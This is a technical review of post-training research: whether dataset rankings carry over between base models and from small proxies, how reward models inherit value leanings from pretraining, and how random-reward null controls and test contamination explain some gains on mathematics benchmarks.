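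This explanation has several problems. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been through alignment, although its pretraining may have included instruction data. Of the four general tests, only IFEval directly measures instruction following, while the others cover reading and exam questions. Qwen3 scored 45.9 on IFEval before fine-tuning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a dataset of answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised that to 63.2, and a mixture of several datasets raised it to 71.2. The five best existing datasets also raised Qwen3's general average by 5.8 to 9.0 points. Qwen3 still had plenty to learn, though perhaps not from the particular datasets that suited Qwen2.5.

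Random noise could also weaken the correlation. If the datasets' true scores have a standard deviation of *s* and each measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of *e*, then the expected correlation between the observed scores is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

When noise is as large as the true differences, a correlation of 0.9 shrinks to 0.45. Noise that large could easily reorder the top of the general ranking on Qwen2.5, where the five best datasets lie within 1.8 points, but it can't explain the largest changes in rank. The code part of AM-Thinking ranked 22nd on Qwen2.5, where it lowered the general score from 51.4 to 49.9, but fourth on Qwen3, where it raised the score from 58.7 to 64.8.

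Noise or a change in scoring may matter more for code. Cai and colleagues ranked MegaScience second and OmniThought sixth for code on Qwen3. A month later, Gao and colleagues reported the opposite order, with OmniThought at 68.1 and MegaScience at 62.5. The base model and datasets were nominally the same, so a low correlation between two base models can't be due entirely to the base model.

Another possible cause is the restriction to top datasets. Cai and colleagues say that they limited their performance analysis to datasets that ranked in the top 50 in each domain. Leaving out the weak ones removes the easiest comparisons. If selection on one model's scores reduces their standard deviation to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation of *r* becomes

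$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

If *r* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.4, the result is 0.47. This kind of selection weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse it. Selecting datasets that rank highly on *at least one* of two models can reverse it, because any selected dataset that ranks poorly on one model must rank highly on the other.

The 23 datasets, however, include both strong and weak performers on the general tests. On Qwen2.5, their general scores range from 47.1 to 62.5, and at least three left the model worse than it was before training. The 23 also do not include the two best code datasets for Qwen2.5, rStar-Coder and OpenCodeReasoning. Restricting the comparison to these datasets may have lowered the correlations somewhat, but it is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

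The individual ranks suggest a better explanation. Nine of the 23 datasets, including MegaScience, EpiCoder and the two from the Tülu 3 project, consist mainly of ordinary answers, while the other 14 are mainly long step-by-step reasoning.

| Kind of answer | Average general rank on Qwen2.5 | Average general rank on Qwen3 | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (9 datasets) | 7.9 | 18.2 | 0.00 |
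| Long reasoning (14 datasets) | 14.6 | 8.0 | 0.12 |

All nine datasets of ordinary answers rank lower on Qwen3 than on Qwen2.5. For example, math-gpt-4o falls from first to 20th, while Light-R1, a set of reasoning traces, rises from 17th to third. The correlation within each group is close to zero, so the negative overall correlation comes from the two groups changing places.

Such a swap could be a real interaction between the data and the base model. Qwen3 may be better prepared to learn from long reasoning, or may gain less from ordinary answers, which would be a limited form of saturation. But the training settings may also have caused it. For Qwen2.5, Cai and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for ordinary data and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for long reasoning. For Qwen3, they list only the higher rate. If they used it for every dataset, they trained Qwen3 on ordinary answers at ten times the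 rate they used for Qwen2.5, which could have damaged Qwen3's existing abilities. The code results on Qwen2.5 are consistent with this explanation, since the nine datasets trained at the lower rate rank second through tenth.

Qwen2.5 also always chose the most probable token when generating its test answers, while Qwen3 sampled with some randomness. Training Qwen3 on the nine datasets at the lower rate would show how much of the reversal is due to the base model. Until someone does that, the −0.323 is poor evidence that general data that are good for one model are bad for the next.

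In a more practical test, Gao and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 rankings to select five sources, mixed about 500,000 examples from them, and trained both models on the result. The mixture averaged 65.6 on Qwen2.5, against 59.6 for the best existing dataset, and 72.8 on Qwen3, against 67.8. Its general data came from math-gpt-4o, the dataset that fell to 20th, yet the mixture gave Qwen3 the highest general score of any dataset they reported, 71.2. Choices made on an older model can therefore still produce a strong dataset for a newer one. Some of the sources may still have been poor choices for Qwen3, because a mixture that covers every domain has an advantage in an average over domains.

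### When gains and final scores disagree

A dataset can keep its rank on every base model and still differ greatly in how much it adds. The mathematics part of AM-Thinking ranked first on all three models:

| Base model | Mathematics score before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 74.5 | +58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 77.4 | +37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 79.7 | +28.5 |

The gains fall from top to bottom while the final scores rise. Reporting only gains would make Llama look like the best match for these data, while reporting only final scores would favour Qwen3. Training on this dataset also narrowed the gap between the weakest and strongest base models from 35.2 points to 5.2. With strong enough data, the choice of base model can matter much less for a particular skill after training than it did before.

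Gains don't always shrink as base models improve. AM-Thinking's code data raised Qwen2.5's code average from 50.1 to 68.7 and Qwen3's from 52.4 to 75.8, so the model that started higher gained more. Cai and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced base model can learn more from post-training, although the settings differed here too.

LIMO, a dataset of only 817 worked solutions to mathematics problems, can help one model and harm another. Cai and colleagues found that it lowered the mathematics score of Llama3.1, the weakest of their three base models. They suggest that weaker models need more examples to learn stably.

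The follow-up makes that explanation doubtful. LIMO raised Qwen2.5's average on five mathematics tests from 39.8 to 44.0 but lowered that of Qwen3, the strongest base, from 51.2 to 46.0. The gain on Qwen2.5 came entirely from the two easier tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, while scores on the three harder ones fell. When Gao and colleagues added four more contests, LIMO lowered the average of both Qwen models.

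The recipe may be part of the problem. At 32 sequences per update, three epochs of LIMO take fewer than 80 updates, while larger datasets get thousands under the same recipe. A later section discusses whether a fixed recipe is fair. Still, LIMO's results show that base strength alone doesn't predict whether a small dataset will help.

Cai and colleagues say they aim to measure the "intrinsic value" of a dataset. Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, define value more narrowly, as a dataset's expected contribution to one target task relative to the other datasets available. They don't assume that the size of this contribution stays the same for another task, model or training procedure. In the simplest version of their method, the value is a dot product of gradients, as in influence functions, so it depends on the starting model. The AM-Thinking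 results fit the narrower definition better, since even when a dataset ranked first on every base model, its value in points varied from one base model to another.

### Can small models predict which data suit large ones?

Developers often compare datasets by training small, cheap models, called proxies, and assume that the dataset that does best will also be best for a large model. The strongest tests of this practice concern pretraining data, where a single full-scale run can cost millions of dollars.

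In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1,050 models on 25 bodies of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion. At 150 million parameters, which takes only about 2% of the computation, the results matched in about 80% of pairs.

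That is useful but far from certain. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and about 60 of those decisions were wrong. Guessing would get about 150 wrong. The team also extrapolated from curves fitted to results at several small sizes, but none of the eight methods they tried gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

How accurately small models predicted the ranking of datasets depended heavily on the test. They needed very little computation to predict it on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but did little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Magnusson and colleagues explain this by comparing the spread between datasets with the variation between random seeds. At 1 billion parameters, the variation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some datasets on most tasks. A small model can only rank datasets whose effects differ by more than that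 variation.

Changing what the proxy measures can help. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy is a poor guide to the data. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct solution, rather than its accuracy, raised the share of right decisions on two coding tests from about chance to 80%, but it did not help on mathematics.

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and used the same rate for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can favour the wrong data, because developers normally tune the settings of a large run to the dataset they have chosen. Wang and Wu's team trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better.

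Their explanation adds a second term to the approximation behind influence functions. After one training step with a learning rate of η, the validation loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^{\top} g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where *g* is the gradient from the dataset, *g*<sub>val</sub> is the gradient from the validation text, and *H* is the Hessian of the validation loss. The second term is normally the cost of overshooting. Suppose that dataset A changes the loss by −2η + 8η² and dataset B by −1.5η + 3η². When η is 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.080 and B by 0.068. When η is 0.15, A lowers it by 0.120 and B by 0.158. A points in the better direction, but B tolerates larger steps.

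Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxy with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 pretraining datasets with target models of up to 1 billion parameters, tuning the target models' settings for each dataset. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for three different proxy models at much lower rates.

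A low learning rate can't reveal an ability that the small model hasn't yet developed. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretraining datasets at four model sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters. Most datasets kept their rank across sizes. But a developer who tested only the smallest model would have rejected MixtureVitae, which ranked near the bottom at that size and rose almost level with FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded set of educational web pages, at the largest.

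MixtureVitae contains much more mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction data than the other datasets. At 1.7 billion parameters, it beat FineWeb-Edu by 0.39 to 0.26 on MMLU and by 0.49 to 0.21 on CommonsenseQA, but lost by 0.59 to 0.64 on the average of the other nine tests. Its rise therefore came from a few abilities that the smallest models barely showed.

The same failure could occur with preference data, which usually work by strengthening something the model can already do. SmolLM2, which could barely program, gained almost nothing from coding pairs that helped Llama a great deal. Bai and colleagues' preference training likewise made their smaller models worse on standard tests while improving the larger ones. But TuluDPO came first on all eight of Djuhera and colleagues' checkpoints, so a test on the smallest, with about 1 billion parameters, would have identified the best of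 the compared datasets for the 8-billion-parameter models.

Preference data are also difficult to test on a small proxy, because pairs far above the proxy's level may be close to the level of a large target. A proxy for preference data should therefore have had similar SFT to the target and already show some of the ability the data are meant to improve. Two proxies of different sizes would be safer than one, because a dataset that ranks higher on the larger proxy than on the smaller one, as MixtureVitae did, may rank higher still on the target.

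## How much do a model's values follow its pretraining and how much its preference data?

Developers use preference data both to improve a model's skills and to change what it favours when no single answer is correct, for example tact over frankness. Pretraining text also contains many such judgments, so a value that a model shows after preference training may have been present before it. Researchers use the word "values" loosely, for whatever a model consistently favours in its scores, choices or stated opinions.

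### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it begins with what that model had learned. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, then train the model on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this inheritance in ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2.

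One method takes a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Because it scores every token instead of a sample, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. The same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

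To test this more widely, the team used a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). They scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, which suggests the scores reflect the meaning of the words and not just a tendency to score some words highly.

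The effect size, Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random ranking from the higher group beats a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The two families therefore overlap heavily. Both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

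A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. The Gemma models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing, so this difference may have little to do with values.

In an earlier analysis of these ten models, the choice between Llama and Gemma accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently the models ranked tokens. Part of that may be due to size, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion.

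### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

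They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. At the optimum of preference training, the log ratio of a response's new and old probabilities depends on its reward, so one can calculate which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio has a practical flaw, which is that it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. The team therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

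$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y) + q(y)}{2}\,\big[\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability in Gemma and *q* is the probability in Llama. A token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. A token that rises from 20% to 40% has a log ratio of 0.69 and a weighted score of 0.21.

On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a bold-text formatting mark. The gap between them was 0.89 with Gemma 2B, 1.45 with the 9B model and 1.94 with the 27B model. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

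However, all 21 pairings used instruction-tuned models, so some of the difference could come from post-training. The check on models without post-training covers one model from each family. Even these models may have seen instruction data in midtraining, so the difference may not come from ordinary web text.

### How many preference pairs it takes to narrow the gap

Public reward models differ in more than their starting checkpoint. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, and others used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

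In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved checkpoints, but it did not close. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training. Training moved the models towards each other by raising the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores for communion words such as "families".

The number of pairs mattered, while their source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow the gap substantially, more than Skywork or HelpSteer contains. Every run lasted two epochs, so a larger dataset also meant more updates. The early plateau on Skywork suggests that more updates on the same pairs wouldn't have been enough, though the team didn't train longer on a small dataset to check.

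That figure of 100,000 doesn't hold for every model. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap between the Qwen and Llama reward models didn't shrink during training on Skywork, and if anything it grew. It was also still there after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

The training method may matter too. Another group's reward models, also built on Llama and Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

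These results concern very short answers, though Christian's earlier work found similar patterns in near-optimal answers of up to nine tokens. The team didn't use the reward models to train an assistant, so it is unclear how much of the difference would appear in ordinary conversation.

### Two models, two preference datasets, two algorithms

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured values in the language models themselves. They did eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting checkpoints (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). Each run consisted of one epoch of SFT on the dataset's chosen responses, then one epoch of preference training.

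The test is about politeness. Someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight options. Calling a one-star cake "amazing" would be kind but false, while "not amazing" spares the baker's feelings and still hints at the truth. The team fitted the choices to a formula that psychologists had developed for human speakers:

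$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

The probability that a speaker says *u* when the true rating is *s* depends on three goals: being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The weights ω show how much each goal counts, and α shows how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

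The starting checkpoint and the preference data both had visible effects. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, with either dataset and either algorithm. In both models, that weight was higher after training on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF, while training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on the listener's feelings. This fits the datasets, since UltraFeedback rewards truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF emphasizes harmlessness more. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge.

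Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and its pretraining may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. The lack of convergence is weak support for this, because a dataset that moves both models by the same amount leaves the distance between them unchanged, however far they move. Testing the claim requires comparing the sizes of the two effects directly, and with one run per combination it is hard to say how much of either is due to chance.

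The PPO runs are also a poor test of the preference data. They all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both datasets. Changing the dataset therefore changed the SFT examples and presumably the prompts, but not the source of the rewards. This may be why PPO moved all four combinations of model and dataset towards a similar balance between honesty and kindness. ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' study, is built on Llama 3, so the Qwen runs may have picked up some of Llama's leanings from it. Under DPO, which used the preference pairs directly, Qwen ended up projecting an almost purely informative stance on both datasets, while Llama remained more balanced.

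### Swapping instruction datasets between base models

A study can separate the effects of pretraining and later training more cleanly if it starts from pretrained models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) does this for cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgment. It uses instruction data and supervised finetuning (SFT), so its results apply to preference data only by analogy.

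One study used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose instruction-tuned versions showed opposite biases on some tests. It trained each model on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. OLMo's dataset was Tulu-2, and T5's was Flan, which was cut from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2 in size. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 12 models.

For each of 32 biases, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the biased version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score between −1 and 1, and the 32 scores form a profile of the model.

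If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar profiles. If pretraining caused them, models that share a pretrained model should. The average distances between profiles favour pretraining:

| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Reduction within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 11% |
| Instruction dataset | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
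| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Pretraining clearly mattered more than the choice of instruction data, but the bias profiles of models built on the same pretrained model were only 11% closer than those of models built on different ones. Much of the distance between two profiles therefore has some other cause, and random variation is a likely one. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did.

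The biases were also hard to see before fine-tuning. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges an argument, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their developers instruction-tuned them, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' instruction datasets, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above zero. Pretraining had apparently affected how each model would respond to fine-tuning, which testing the models beforehand would not have revealed.

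The two models differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers all three. The team also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This may have kept the models closer to where they started, and the same concern applies to the reward models that Christian's team trained. However, versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT (a set of ChatGPT conversations) gave a similar result. Their training settings differed, so this comparison is less well controlled.

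### How much of the base effect comes from earlier post-training

Llama Instruct and Qwen Instruct differ in pretraining, but also in SFT and preference data that their developers haven't released. Comparing them therefore measures the effect of the whole starting checkpoint. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that post-training accounts for some of that effect.

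Eight language models answered 977 prompts, and different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This difference remained when the reward models were grouped by preference data. The preference data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tülu 3 pairs, some of which contain responses from Tülu itself, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's pairs did.

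Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, but reward models built on Tülu checkpoints ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama Instruct did. Shared pretraining can't explain this difference, so reward models must also inherit preferences from post-training.

The choice of checkpoint also affected how useful the reward models were for training. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama Instruct and another from Tülu's SFT checkpoint, using the same preference pairs and settings. The Llama one scored higher on their benchmark, 69.4 against 60.0. But when they trained Tülu's SFT checkpoint with PPO, its average over nine tests rose from 54.1 to 59.5 with the Tülu reward model and to only 56.4 with the Llama one.

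They also trained reward models from pretrained checkpoints, using the Tülu 3 and Skywork pairs together. The scores below show how often each reward model picked the right response out of four. In the safety test, the right response declines a harmful request at least in part.

| Starting checkpoint | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 82.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 83.1 | 68.3 |
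| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 79.8 | 71.6 |

Llama's instruction-tuned checkpoint leads Qwen's by 9.8 points on safety, but the pretrained checkpoints differ by only 0.4. Llama's advantage therefore came almost entirely from post-training, though a comparison of only the instruction-tuned versions might have led readers to credit pretraining. In mathematics, Qwen was already 7.1 points ahead after pretraining. These are the best results from several settings, selected on the same benchmark, so small differences mean little. Selection is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly ten points.

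In the same experiments, the choice of checkpoint affected safety more than the choice of preference data. Using the Skywork pairs instead of the Tülu 3 pairs raised safety by 5.3 points for Llama Instruct and 5.2 for Qwen Instruct, while using Llama instead of Qwen raised it by 8.3 or 8.4 points, depending on the data. The data mattered more for factuality. Using the Tülu 3 pairs instead of the Skywork pairs raised it by 12.9 points for Llama and 8.5 for Qwen, while using Llama instead of Qwen raised it by at most 6.3. There are about 270,000 Tülu 3 pairs and 80,000 Skywork pairs, so these dataset effects also include a difference in size.

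Another comparison suggests that models with the same pretraining can have unrelated preferences. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, criticism and the loss of memory between conversations. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes, were built on the same pretrained Llama, but their preferences had a correlation of 0.05. Llama Instruct's preferences were much closer to those of DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57), which share none of its weights.

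Noise may explain this result. Only 37.1% of Hermes's answers could be scored, compared with 91.1% of Llama's, and Hermes did not correlate above 0.26 with any other model. Hung accepts that the data can't distinguish noisy preferences from truly different ones. The estimate is also imprecise, since a correlation of 0.05 over 15 outcomes has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55.

The question format also affected the results. Hung used five formats, including a forced choice and a trade-off against points. In the five models with complete enough data, which excluded both Hermes and Llama, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. The results of any study that measures values with a single format, including those on one-word answers and cakes, may therefore reflect the format as much as the model.

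### Training data that changed a model's values

Targeted data can change values quickly. To check their scoring formula, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered questions about the best thing with words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The model then answered every new question of that kind with one of the ten trained words. Narrowing the gap between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 pairs of general preference data, probably in part because few of those pairs concern love or freedom.

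Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions on topics such as immigration and abortion through post-training. They started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the balance quickly, and the change depended heavily on the dataset. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supporting share by 15.

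Preference training on UltraFeedback usually had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues found that its chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same values, so the pairs provide little signal for changing the model's values. On pairs they built to differ clearly in values, preference training reshaped the model's opinions, and the results varied by algorithm. Their conclusion that ordinary preference training rarely changes values is a little too strong, because support on climate change rose by 27 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

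In an even more controlled experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built training sets with 0% to 100% of the answers from one group, then used SFT to train 11 copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on these sets. Among answers that matched either party's, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. All 11 had the same pretraining, so the difference came from the SFT data. On questions that the training sets didn't cover, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less.

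Liu and colleagues then tried to bring the 11 models back to an even split. A second round of SFT succeeded for all of them when 40% to 60% of its answers came from Democrats. DPO preserved much more of the starting opinions, as expected of a method that measures change against a reference model. Balanced pairs left each model close to where it had started, and correcting an extreme model required a clear majority of pairs from the other side. A preference dataset with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers could therefore produce a model whose answers lean toward either party, depending on the earlier SFT.

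## When would the score have risen without good data?

A model's score can rise after training even if the data or rewards taught it nothing about which answers are better. Practice with the test's format may be enough, or training may draw out answers that the model already knew. A null control measures such gains. It is a training run whose data or rewards carry no useful signal, while everything else stays the same. If *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the score before training, *Y*<sub>null</sub> the score after the null run and *Y* the score after training on the real data, the reported gain has two parts:

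$$Y - Y_0 = (Y - Y_{\text{null}}) + (Y_{\text{null}} - Y_0)$$

Only the first part can come from the signal in the data. The best-known null controls come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, so they apply to preference data only by analogy.

### Random rewards on mathematics problems

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with the GRPO algorithm. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and each receives a reward of 1 or 0, normally 1 if the answer is correct. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The team tried other rules for assigning rewards, with the same problems and settings. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

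| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the null control. It produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points, which leaves 7.7 attributable to information about which answers were correct. Rewarding wrong answers is only an approximate null control, because the team chose wrong answers that the model often gave, and these may come from partly sound reasoning.

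The results were very different on other models. OLMo 2 7B made significant gains only from correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse under uninformative ones. The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a contest newer than any of the models, the weak and uninformative rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. A null result from one model and test therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different model or test.

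The size of the effect is also uncertain. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by a co-author, gives earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

### Did training amplify an existing habit?

Random rewards favour no solution on average, yet they move the model in a useful direction. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits each update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm can lower it but not raise it further. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm can only raise it. A token with a probability of 2% easily rises by more than 20%, and training then pushes it back down. A token with a probability of 90% would have to exceed 108%, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates,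 the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write, whatever the rewards.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing solutions as Python code, which it can't run. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a complete switch to code would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is about half of what random rewards added, which suggests that the habit is only part of the explanation.

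Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. The original team had found that the effect of random rewards depended on clipping, but in the new runs on the same model, random rewards often helped with clipping off and sometimes hurt with it on. Chen, Li and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small correction that always pushes in the same direction adds up.

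Their alternative explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards mislead them less. Suppose 12 of 16 solutions to a problem are correct. Correct rewards would give those 12 a combined push of 12 × 4/16, or 3, and random rewards lose some of this. But by their formula the expected loss is also 3, so on average random rewards give no push towards correct solutions. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why their scores rise.

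Chen and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs outside Qwen. A Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before the unclipped run broke down. They take this as evidence against contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on the same test.

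### Had the model seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% of them. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any questions from LiveMathBench, a newer test. This is strong evidence that many of the MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

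The test can still miss near-copies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept its accuracy when Shao's team changed the numbers in familiar questions, and Interconnects suggests that the model may have trained on the same questions with different numbers.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. In the run with correct rewards, the reward depended on how close the answer came to the true value. Performance rose steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones and collapsed with inverted ones. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500, and kept that conclusion in the version published in March 2026. They also found that part of the apparent gain came from an understated baseline, which the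 next section discusses.

Besides being new, the fresh problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they require long calculations but no decision about how to solve them. Habits that help with competition questions may therefore be useless on them. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help Qwen with every kind of mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that memory caused the whole gain on MATH-500.

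In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for that memory inside the model. Training Qwen on wrong rewards made the MATH-500 answers more predictable to it and the text as a whole less so, while for Llama and OLMo both became less predictable. They also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen into the original, layer by layer. This restored many correct answers, and they traced retrieval of memorized answers to layers 18 to 20. According to the paper's summary, weakening this pathway shrank the suspicious gains and left performance on new questions mostly unchanged.

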